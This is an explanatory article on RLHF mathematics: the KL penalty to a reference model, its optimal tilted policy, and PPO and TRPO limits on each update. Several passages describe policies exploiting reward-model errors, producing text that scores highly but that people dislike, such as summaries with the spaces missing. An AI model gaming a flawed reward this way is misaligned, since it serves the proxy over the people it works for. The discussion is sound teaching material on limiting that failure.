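# The KL penalty to a reference model and the limit on each policy update in RLHF

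## Language models as policies, and the divergence between two of them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. People compare the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and being scored on the results, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release.

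During the reinforcement learning stage, two restraints limit how much the language model changes. One depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the other on how far it has moved in the current update. Both require a measure of the difference between two language models.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its n tokens:

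π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The letter π stands for the policy being trained.

That policy starts as a pretrained model, which engineers fine-tune on demonstrations, or prompts paired with answers that people wrote. The result is called the supervised fine-tuned model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that imitation training does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact,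 from a harmless one, such as a different synonym. Comparisons between answers provide that information, so they can supplement the demonstrations.

### The reward model and the text it knows

The reward model is usually a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Its training data are human choices. For each pair in which a person preferred y_w to y_l, training minimises

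−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

so the difference between two scores acts as the log odds that a person prefers the first response. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. The loss depends on differences only, which leaves the zero point free, and Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero.

A reward model is imprecise even on responses like those it was trained on. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained on four, the reward models predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth 69.6% of the time. The larger problem arises during reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever text scores highest. The human comparisons used to train the reward model cover responses from a particular set of models, mostly the supervised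 one. The search can reach text unlike any of those responses, where no human choice has corrected the scores.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with different amounts of optimisation, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. Collecting new comparisons during training can help. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) kept collecting human choices on the current policy's output and retraining the reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's output. On simpler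 style tasks, the extra comparisons made no clear difference. Human labels cost money and take time, though, and the other remedy is to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably.

### Measuring the difference between two policies

"Close" needs a number, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same responses,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · [log p(y) − log q(y)]

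which is the average, under p, of log p minus log q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (with base 2 it would be the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits).

A case small enough for hand calculation is a prompt with two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Suppose the supervised model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy after some training gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2. Then

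KL(policy‖supervised) = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

If the two models are swapped, the average is over the supervised model's even split instead, which gives 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters.

The two divergences are close in this example, but they differ more at the extremes. If the policy stops answering "no" altogether, KL(policy‖supervised) rises only to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the reverse divergence grows without limit. If the supervised model had instead given "yes" a probability of one in a thousand and the policy still gave it 0.8, KL(policy‖supervised) would be about 5 nats. A policy can therefore drop many of the supervised model's answers with only a modest increase in KL(policy‖supervised), but producing answers that the supervised model would almost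 never give increases it sharply. RLHF uses this order for the penalty to the starting model. The order suits the concern about the reward model, which is far more about unfamiliar text than missing text.

Real language models have too many possible responses to sum over. Ziegler and colleagues used the GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their style tasks used 24-token responses, which gives roughly 10¹¹³ possibilities. A training program instead estimates the divergence by drawing responses from the policy, computing log π(y|x) minus the other model's log-probability for each one, and averaging the results. A single response can give a negative value. In the yes/no case, "yes" contributes +0.47 and "no" contributes −0.92, and their average, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.193.

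A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The KL divergence between two models over whole responses is therefore a sum of per-token terms, each averaged over the text the policy produced up to that point. Longer responses can accumulate more divergence, so a KL figure means little unless the response length is also given. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats over 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token.

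*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Reddit summarisation work with open models and reported two runs of a one-billion-parameter model that diverged too far, ending at a KL of around 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the policies had moved by at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and one of them consisted of whole sentences with the spaces missing. Both runs had a KL penalty, yet they achieved a higher total, score minus penalty, than the healthier runs, so the fault lay in the scores rather than the optimiser.

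### The training loop

The standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows.

1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The program records the probability that the policy gave to each token it drew.
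2. The reward model scores every finished response, and the program subtracts the penalty for divergence from the supervised model.
3. The program estimates an advantage for each token.
4. An optimiser changes the policy's parameters several times, using the same batch each time.
5. The program throws the batch away, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

The advantage in step 3 is how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same position. It is defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the policy's expected total reward from the text s, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward after adding token a. If a half-written summary has an expected reward of 2.0 and the next token raises it to 2.6, the token's advantage is 0.6, and training makes the token more likely in that position. A negative advantage makes it less likely. V isn't known exactly, so PPO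 trains another network, the value function, to predict it. Subtracting V matters because a score of 2 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1, but bad on one where it usually gets 3.

Step 4 reuses the batch because generating and scoring responses takes a lot of computation. After the first change of parameters, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, so the program has to reweight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its recorded one. At the start of each round that ratio is exactly 1, and Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, partly to keep it so. As the ratios drift from 1, the estimate of improvement (the surrogate objective) becomes less reliable. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated, unrestrained steps on one batch often produced "destructively large policy updates".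 PPO therefore limits the update in each round, most often by clipping, which removes the incentive to push a ratio beyond a set range.

This training stage keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the supervised model, the reward model and the value function. Only the policy and the value function are trained. Stiennon and colleagues made all four the same size, with 6.7 billion parameters each at their larger scale. Huang's team, in its runs with 6.9 billion parameters, moved the frozen copy and the reward model out of the graphics processors' memory to make room. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer relative of PPO, drops the value function. As Lambert explains, it samples several responses to each prompt and compares each with the group's average. The previous round's policy usually doesn't have to be kept in memory, since the recorded token probabilities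 are enough to compute the ratios.

### Two points of comparison

During training, RLHF usually compares the policy with two earlier models: the one that training began from and the one that existed at the start of the current round. The starting model stays fixed for the whole run, but the "previous" policy is replaced every round. With the settings of Huang and colleagues (a million responses in batches of 512, four passes over each batch), a run uses about 1,950 different previous policies.

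Limiting the divergence between successive policies does not limit the divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the yes/no policy's probability of answering yes rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in six rounds of 0.05 each. Each round's policy diverges from the previous one by at most about 0.007 nats, and the six divergences sum to 0.034. The divergence from the starting policy is 0.193 nats, more than five times that sum. KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so many small steps in one direction produce a much larger divergence than the sum of the individual ones, and a run of 1,950 rounds allows many such steps.

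The penalty for diverging from the starting model changes the policy that training aims for. The limit on each round seems to affect mainly the path to that policy, though in some cases it can also change the outcome. Replacing the starting model partway through training can change the outcome too.

The rest depends on keeping the two apart on paper, with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | When it changes |
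|---|---|---|
| π | the policy in training | at every parameter update |
| π_ref | the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one | never, in the standard set-up |
| π_t | the previous policy, as it stood at the start of round t | once per round |
| β | strength of the anchor penalty, −β KL(π‖π_ref) | fixed, or adjusted to hit a KL target |
| η | step size of the step limit, −(1/η) KL(π‖π_t) in penalty form | fixed, or adjusted during the run |

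A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, while a larger η lets each update move the policy further from the previous one.

The symbol β has two meanings in the original papers. Schulman and colleagues multiply a divergence from the previous policy by β, so their β corresponds to 1/η here, and they put the old policy first in the divergence. In the RLHF papers from Ziegler and colleagues onwards, β multiplies the divergence from the reference model. Both uses occur in RLHF training, which takes its algorithm from the first paper and its penalised reward from the others.

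## The penalty to a fixed reference model and the policy it selects

Standard RLHF trains the policy to maximise its average score minus the anchor penalty:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses that the policy produces, and the training program also averages J over prompts. Ziegler and colleagues built the penalty into the score of each response and trained on the modified reward

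R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

whose average under π is J. A response that has become twenty times more likely than it was under the reference model loses β · ln 20, or about 3β. A response that has become less likely gains a little.

Without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward model's scores matched human preferences perfectly. The best policy would still answer every request for a poem about the sea with the same poem. With the penalty, the best policy is a different one, which has an exact formula.

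### Deriving the best policy

For a single prompt, both parts of J are sums over responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

The score r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). With that substitution every term in the bracket has a factor of β:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) · [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

This is nearly a KL divergence, but the products π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, fixes that:

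π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Replacing the product with Z · π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the penalised score J is the same as minimising the KL divergence to π*. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z, there. The policy π* is the anchored optimum. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes it as the reference model tilted towards high reward, and s = 1/β measures the tilt.

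In the yes/no example, where the reference model is evenly split, suppose the reward model scores "yes" 1 and "no" 0, and β is 0.72. Then exp(1/β) is about 4. Multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) gives about 2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", so Z is about 2.5 and the anchored optimum answers "yes" with probability 0.8. That policy lies 0.193 nats from the reference, as before, so J is 0.8 − 0.72 · 0.193, or about 0.66. A policy that stays at the reference gets 0.5. A policy that always answers "yes" also gets about 0.5, because the penalty of 0.72 · 0.693, or about 0.5, cancels its higher score.

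A network can represent only some distributions, so training can at best find the one closest to π*. Ziegler's team measured how close PPO came on a task with a known reward, a classifier's log odds that a text is a positive review. They estimated the optimum's score by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the policy scored well below the optimum at the same KL, and longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only near the reference, because at a divergence of 8 nats it takes on the order of e⁸, or 3,000, samples before responses that are likely under the optimum appear. The team found the comparison impractical at larger divergences.

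### What β controls

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about the odds between two responses a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If one response scores β higher than another, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the first rather than the second by e. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, so the reward model's zero point doesn't matter. Its scale does, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from different projects are therefore comparable only if the scores have the same spread. Ziegler's team rescaled scores to a variance of 1 on the reference model's own output, then used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. An advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 22,000 in the first case and 3 × 10¹⁴ in the second.

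For the yes/no prompt, the optimum moves with β as follows.

| β | Probability of "yes" | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every response, so the optimal policy is close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response that the reference model can produce.

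The formula multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, so a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the anchored optimum, however high its score. The penalty also rules out such a response, because giving it any positive probability makes KL(π‖π_ref) infinite.

Language models give almost every token some probability, though, so in practice the concern is very unlikely responses. If one response is 10²⁰ times less likely than another under the reference model, the optimal policy makes them equally likely when the unlikely one scores 46β higher, which is 4.6 at β = 0.1 and only 1.4 at β = 0.03. The KL penalty penalizes unfamiliar text, but a large enough scoring error can outweigh it. That is how the diverged runs of Huang and colleagues could produce poor summaries with a higher total.

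### Where the penalty came from and what it is for

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while paying for deviation from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to a neural network that composed melodies. The network had learned from existing music, and the reward came from rules of music theory. The rules could not capture everything that makes a melody pleasant, and earlier methods used the trained network only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. The team kept a frozen copy of the network as the prior and maximised

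E[r]/c − KL(π‖prior)

which is J divided by β, with c in the role of β. People rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network.

*Sequence Tutor* also compares its prior with those of two older algorithms. G-learning penalised divergence from a uniform distribution, which amounts to rewarding variety. Ψ-learning penalised divergence from the previous iteration's policy, which made each update more cautious while the algorithm still solved the unpenalised problem. The same KL penalty can therefore keep a policy near a fixed reference or limit the size of each update, depending on which policy is the second argument of the divergence.

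In Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, the method reached human preferences. The team trained chatbots on a fixed collection of conversations, with rewards drawn from signs such as a user's positive sentiment or a longer chat. The system could not try out new replies during training, and its estimates of future reward tended to be too high for replies that the data did not cover. The penalty kept it near replies that resembled real conversation. They explained its effect by splitting it in two:

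−KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π_ref(y)] + H(π)

The first part rewards text that the reference model finds plausible. The second, the entropy H, rewards spreading probability over many responses.

The KL penalty needs both its reference-model term and its entropy term. In *Sequence Tutor*, the version with only the reference-model term had a deterministic optimal policy, which always chose the same action in a given state. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests the opposite case, an entropy bonus with no reference model. As a policy drifts from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus instead gives a response a larger reward the less likely it becomes, so nothing returns the policy to coherent text. In those experiments, the entropy-only runs were fragile across model sizes, while runs with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable.

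Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty into RLHF and gave it three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only whether a continuation had the desired style, such as being positive and happy, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

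These purposes apply under different conditions. Variety is worth protecting even when the reward is perfect. Keeping the reward valid matters only when the reward is a learned approximation, where drift and reward error can form a feedback loop, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes. The third purpose applies when the reward leaves out something that the reference model already does well. When a program can check the reward exactly, the second purpose matters much less, but the other two may still apply.

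### A fixed β or a KL budget

An engineer can choose β directly, or choose how far the policy may move and let β follow. The second approach is a constrained problem:

maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε

The usual technique for such problems is to subtract the KL's excess over the budget, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier β, from the expected reward. The objective becomes E_π[r] − β(KL(π‖π_ref) − ε). The term βε is a constant, so the best policy is again the anchored optimum, and each budget ε has its own β. In the yes/no example, a budget of 0.193 nats corresponds to β = 0.72. A budget above 0.69 nats doesn't bind, because the KL is no larger than that even when the policy always answers "yes", and the multiplier is then zero.

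The multiplier is also the extra average score allowed per additional nat of budget, for a small change in the budget. In the table, going from 0.11 to 0.19 nats raises the average score from 0.73 to 0.80, a rate of about 0.84 per nat, which lies between the two values of β, 1 and 0.72. In a real run, the budget limits the average KL over prompts, and a single β applies to all prompts. Prompts whose likely responses vary widely in score use more of the budget than prompts whose responses all score about the same.

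On paper the two forms are interchangeable. In training they differ, because a run usually stops before reaching its optimum. Ziegler's team found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. A higher score might have meant better training or just a larger departure from the reference. For some experiments they therefore set a KL target and adjusted β after each round:

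e_t = clip((KL(π_t‖π_ref) − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

The first line computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second changes β by a tenth of that percentage. With a target of 8 nats and a measured value of 8.8, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. The divergence is zero at the start of training, so β falls by 2% a round until it is within 20% of the target. At that maximum rate β takes about 35 rounds to double or halve, and a run of two million continuations in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 rounds.

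The 8-nat target was for the classifier task. For the styles that people judged, the team set 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, over the same 24 tokens. The summarisation runs kept β fixed. PPO has an adaptive rule that looks similar, but it uses the divergence from the previous policy.

The controller makes runs comparable in their average divergence, but each change to β also changes the anchored optimum, so the objective keeps moving until β settles. A KL budget also doesn't transfer easily between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained stably while using only a small KL budget, and workable budgets differed with model size. According to Lambert's lecture, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β (0.05 in the open-instruct training code), or to no penalty in many recipes that reward checkable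 answers.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the anchored optimum π* as the result of Bayesian inference, which revises beliefs in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, a belief about which responses are reasonable before any are scored. The reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

To make this exact, suppose that each response is either acceptable or not, and that response y is acceptable with probability exp(r(y)/β). That requires scores of zero or less, which subtracting a constant achieves whenever the scores have an upper limit. Bayes' rule then gives

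P(y | acceptable) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

which is the anchored optimum. Z becomes the chance that a response from the reference model is acceptable, and the earlier identity shows that J/β can never exceed log Z. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound, and raising it to approximate a posterior is variational inference.

The anchored optimum π* can be sampled without training. A program could draw a response y from the reference model, keep it with probability exp(r(y)/β), and otherwise draw again. The responses it kept would follow π* exactly. If the only rule is that a chatbot must never swear, this procedure discards every response with a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The program would need 1/Z attempts on average for each response it kept, which quickly becomes impractical as the reward tilts the distribution further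 from the reference model. Reinforcement learning can be seen as a way to do that work once, during training.

In the Bayesian view, a run can also fail either because the target is wrong, through an error in the scores, β or the reference model, or because the optimiser did not reach the target. PPO fell short on the classifier task because it did not reach the target. A fluent but false answer that scores well suggests that the target is wrong.

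Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this problem. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence term, while generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence to a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives comparable results. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, adds that the penalised reward depends on the policy's own parameters, so it isn't a reward in the standard sense. The argument shows that the divergence term is essential. It is less convincing as a case that the reward is not, since a target distribution still has to encode what people want, and in RLHF the scores do that.

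They acknowledge that the interpretation also offers little help in choosing β. They say it does not yet explain a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that the average score during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A short calculation partly explains this. If the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a tilt of s raises the average score by sσ² at a divergence of s²σ²/2. The gain is then σ√(2 · KL), so doubling it takes four times the divergence. However, this describes the optimal policies under the penalty, and Bai's team measured policies still in training.

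### A limit on damage, not a correction

Bayesian inference from bad evidence gives a bad posterior, and the same is true here. If the reward model's score is the true value of a response plus an error, the anchored optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(true value/β) · exp(error/β)

The tilt magnifies the reward's error exactly as much as its true value. A larger β shrinks both, so it reduces the harm from errors but also gives up some of the benefit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet make this objection in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where they call the KL term a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy without correcting the reward.

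The penalty protects best against reward-model errors on text that the reference model would rarely write, and does little about errors on text it already produces. In Ziegler's summarisation experiments, for example, labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the pretrained model sometimes copied sentences from the source. After training with the penalty, the policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. When training started from a model supervised on human-written summaries, the figures were 6% and 30%. The starting model seems to have mattered a great deal, but labels were collected during training, so the reward models probably differed too.

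Wang and colleagues correct the reward instead. Their method considers every reward function within a set distance of the learned one and minimises the most the policy could fall short of the best policy for any of them. On their benchmark, its peak score on a separate "gold" reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The gold reward is itself a proxy for human judgement, so this result only checks one proxy against another. One version of the method still uses the KL divergence from the reference model to decide how much to distrust the learned reward. As that distrust grows, the method's theoretical optimum approaches a uniform distribution over all responses, whereas the optimum under a growing KL penalty returns to the reference model, which is a working language model.

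## Limits on each update, from trust regions to clipping

The anchor penalty makes drift from the reference model costly, but it sets no limit on how far one round of training may move the policy. Each round needs such a limit because the program judges its progress by the surrogate objective, which relies on the batch that the previous policy π_t wrote:

L(π) = E_{π_t}[Σ ρ · A(s, a)], where ρ = π(a|s)/π_t(a|s)

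The sum runs over the tokens of a response, s is the text before token a, and A(s, a) is the token's advantage under the previous policy.

### Why the surrogate works only near the previous policy

At π = π_t, the surrogate has the same gradient as the true expected reward, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that this does not determine how large the step can be.

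Suppose a model answers complaints in two sentences and independently puts an apology in each with probability p. A reply with exactly one apology scores 1, and any other reply scores 0. The true average score is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. If the previous policy has p = 0.2, its average score is 0.32, and the surrogate estimates the change in average score as 1.2(p − 0.2). This estimate keeps rising past p = 0.5, where the true average starts to fall.

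| p under the new policy | Average score that the surrogate predicts | True average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 0 |

The prediction is a straight line because the surrogate evaluates each sentence as if the other still came from the previous policy. Under that policy the other sentence usually contains no apology, so the surrogate predicts that adding one to either sentence raises the score. An optimiser that maximised the surrogate with no limit on the update would end at p = 1, where the predicted score exceeds the highest possible score but every reply actually scores 0. In longer responses the same error arises at every token, because the surrogate averages over the prefixes that the previous policy generates and ignores how the new policy's earlier changes lead to different ones.

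Sampling adds another error. A token to which π_t gave a probability of 0.001 appears about once in a thousand draws. If the new policy gives it 0.5, each such draw gets a weight of 500, and a batch without that token provides no information about it.

### TRPO's constraint

Schulman, Levine and their co-authors turned this into a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward:

J(π) ≥ J(π_t) + L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_t(·|s)‖π(·|s))

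J is the total reward that the run maximises, and the last term takes the largest divergence over all texts s. When π equals π_t, the right-hand side equals J(π_t). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value therefore has a higher J than π_t, and an algorithm that maximises the right-hand side every round never lowers J.

The difficulty is that C is very large. It equals 4 · A_max · γ/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value and γ is a discount just below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so only tiny steps would be allowed. Language model training usually has no discount, which makes C infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for responses of at most T tokens, with a penalty of 2T(T − 1) times the largest possible reward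 times D². Here D is the largest total variation distance at any position, and total variation is the amount of probability that moves, computed as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For a 50-token response, keeping the penalty below a tenth of the largest reward would require D to stay under about 0.0045.

TRPO, as the 2015 method is known, therefore uses the bound as a motivation and solves a constrained problem instead:

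maximise L(π) subject to E_s[KL(π_t(·|s)‖π(·|s))] ≤ δ

The trust region is the region where the constraint holds. The constraint limits the average divergence instead of the maximum because limiting the divergence at every possible text would require too many constraints to handle. The average and maximum constraints performed similarly in Schulman and colleagues' experiments.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out how the algorithm solves this approximately. It replaces the surrogate with a straight-line approximation and the KL divergence with a quadratic one,

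KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the network's parameters and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to each parameter. The algorithm computes the best step for these approximations, then shortens it until the actual divergence is within δ.

TRPO puts the previous policy first in the divergence, while the anchor penalty in RLHF puts the reference model second. Some later work reverses TRPO's order. For example, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the trust region by KL(π‖π_t) ≤ δ and calls δ the step size. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), the improvement guarantee holds in either order. For small steps, the order also barely changes the divergence. When the yes/no policy moves the probability of one answer from 0.5 to 0.55, the two divergences are 0.00501 and 0.00503 nats. Which policy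 a formula names is therefore a much better sign of the restraint it describes than the order is.

### The two limits in PPO

TRPO's matrix calculations are awkward for large networks, and the method doesn't work with dropout or with a policy and value function that share parameters. In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues aimed for similar reliability with ordinary gradient steps and tested two ways to limit each policy update.

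The penalty version of PPO subtracts (1/η) · KL(π_t‖π) from the surrogate. A single coefficient rarely suits a whole run, so the program measures the divergence after each round and compares it with a target. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, 1/η doubles for the next round. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, 1/η halves. With a target of 0.01 nats, the coefficient does not change when the divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. This rule is much rougher than the controller Ziegler's team used for β, but PPO's coefficient controls only the size of the next step, and the results were not very sensitive to the factors 1.5 and 2.

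The second limit is clipping, which replaces each token's term in the surrogate with

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function returns ρ when it lies in the range and the nearer end of the range otherwise. A common ε is 0.2 (unrelated to the KL budget ε of the anchor penalty). For a token with an advantage of 0.6, the term grows from 0.6 to 0.72 as the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2. Beyond 1.2 the term stays at 0.72, so making the token more likely brings no further gain. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped value, 0.42, and the gradient still pushes the token's probability up.

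| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | gradient raises the probability | gradient raises the probability | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | gradient lowers the probability | gradient lowers the probability |

Schulman's team compared the limits by testing each one on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task. On each task, a score of 0 is the result of the random starting policy and 1 is the best result.

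| Limit on each update | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| KL penalty, adaptive coefficient | target 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| KL penalty, fixed coefficient | 1/η = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Having some limit mattered far more than which limit was used. The runs without one scored below the starting policy on average, because of a very bad result on one task, while the gap between the best clipping run and the best KL run was 0.08. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and controlled a few joints at a time. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the comparison carries over to it only weakly.

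### What clipping leaves unbounded

Clipping doesn't enforce a trust region, though it is often described as one. It removes a token's own gradient once the token's ratio has passed the bound in the direction that the advantage favours. Clipping doesn't pull the ratio back, and other tokens' gradients can push it further because all tokens share the same parameters. According to *OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026), clipping doesn't bound the optimiser's step, the change in the parameters, the KL divergence or the cumulative drift of the policy.

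Clipping does not limit the first optimiser step of each round. In textbook PPO, all ratios equal 1 at that point, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. A learning rate that is too high can carry the policy far past the bound in one step, after which clipping only stops the affected tokens from pushing it further in the same direction. Clipping would therefore not protect a run that takes only one step per batch.

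Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the clipped gradient exactly. The coefficient is a step function that jumps at the clipping boundary to the value that cancels the sample's gradient. On five simulated control tasks, the two versions gave indistinguishable training curves. An ordinary KL penalty, however, keeps growing as the policy moves away from the previous one, until it outweighs the surrogate and pushes the policy back, whereas the penalty equivalent to clipping only cancels the surrogate's gradient. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes the KL penalty, which implies a trust region of some size, from the clipped objective, which "does not define a formal trust region". The clipped objective still has theoretical guarantees of improvement under a general framework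 called mirror learning, but these assume that each round maximises the objective, which a few noisy gradient steps only approximate.

Smoothing the clipping boundary doesn't reliably limit how far the policy moves. Rane's team replaced clipping with a squared margin whose gradient shrinks gradually to zero, and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues with three seeds per method. With PPO-style advantages, the change raised the final reward-model score from 0.195 to 0.500. With group-relative advantages (GRPO) from two responses per prompt, the score fell from 0.488 to 0.457 but varied less between seeds. The GRPO runs drifted much further than the PPO runs from the policy that had written the batch, and the smooth margin did not consistently reduce that drift. Three seeds are too few to settle a difference of 0.03, but the drift in both GRPO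 variants fits the argument that zeroing a token's gradient does little to limit changes to the whole network.

### The idealised step

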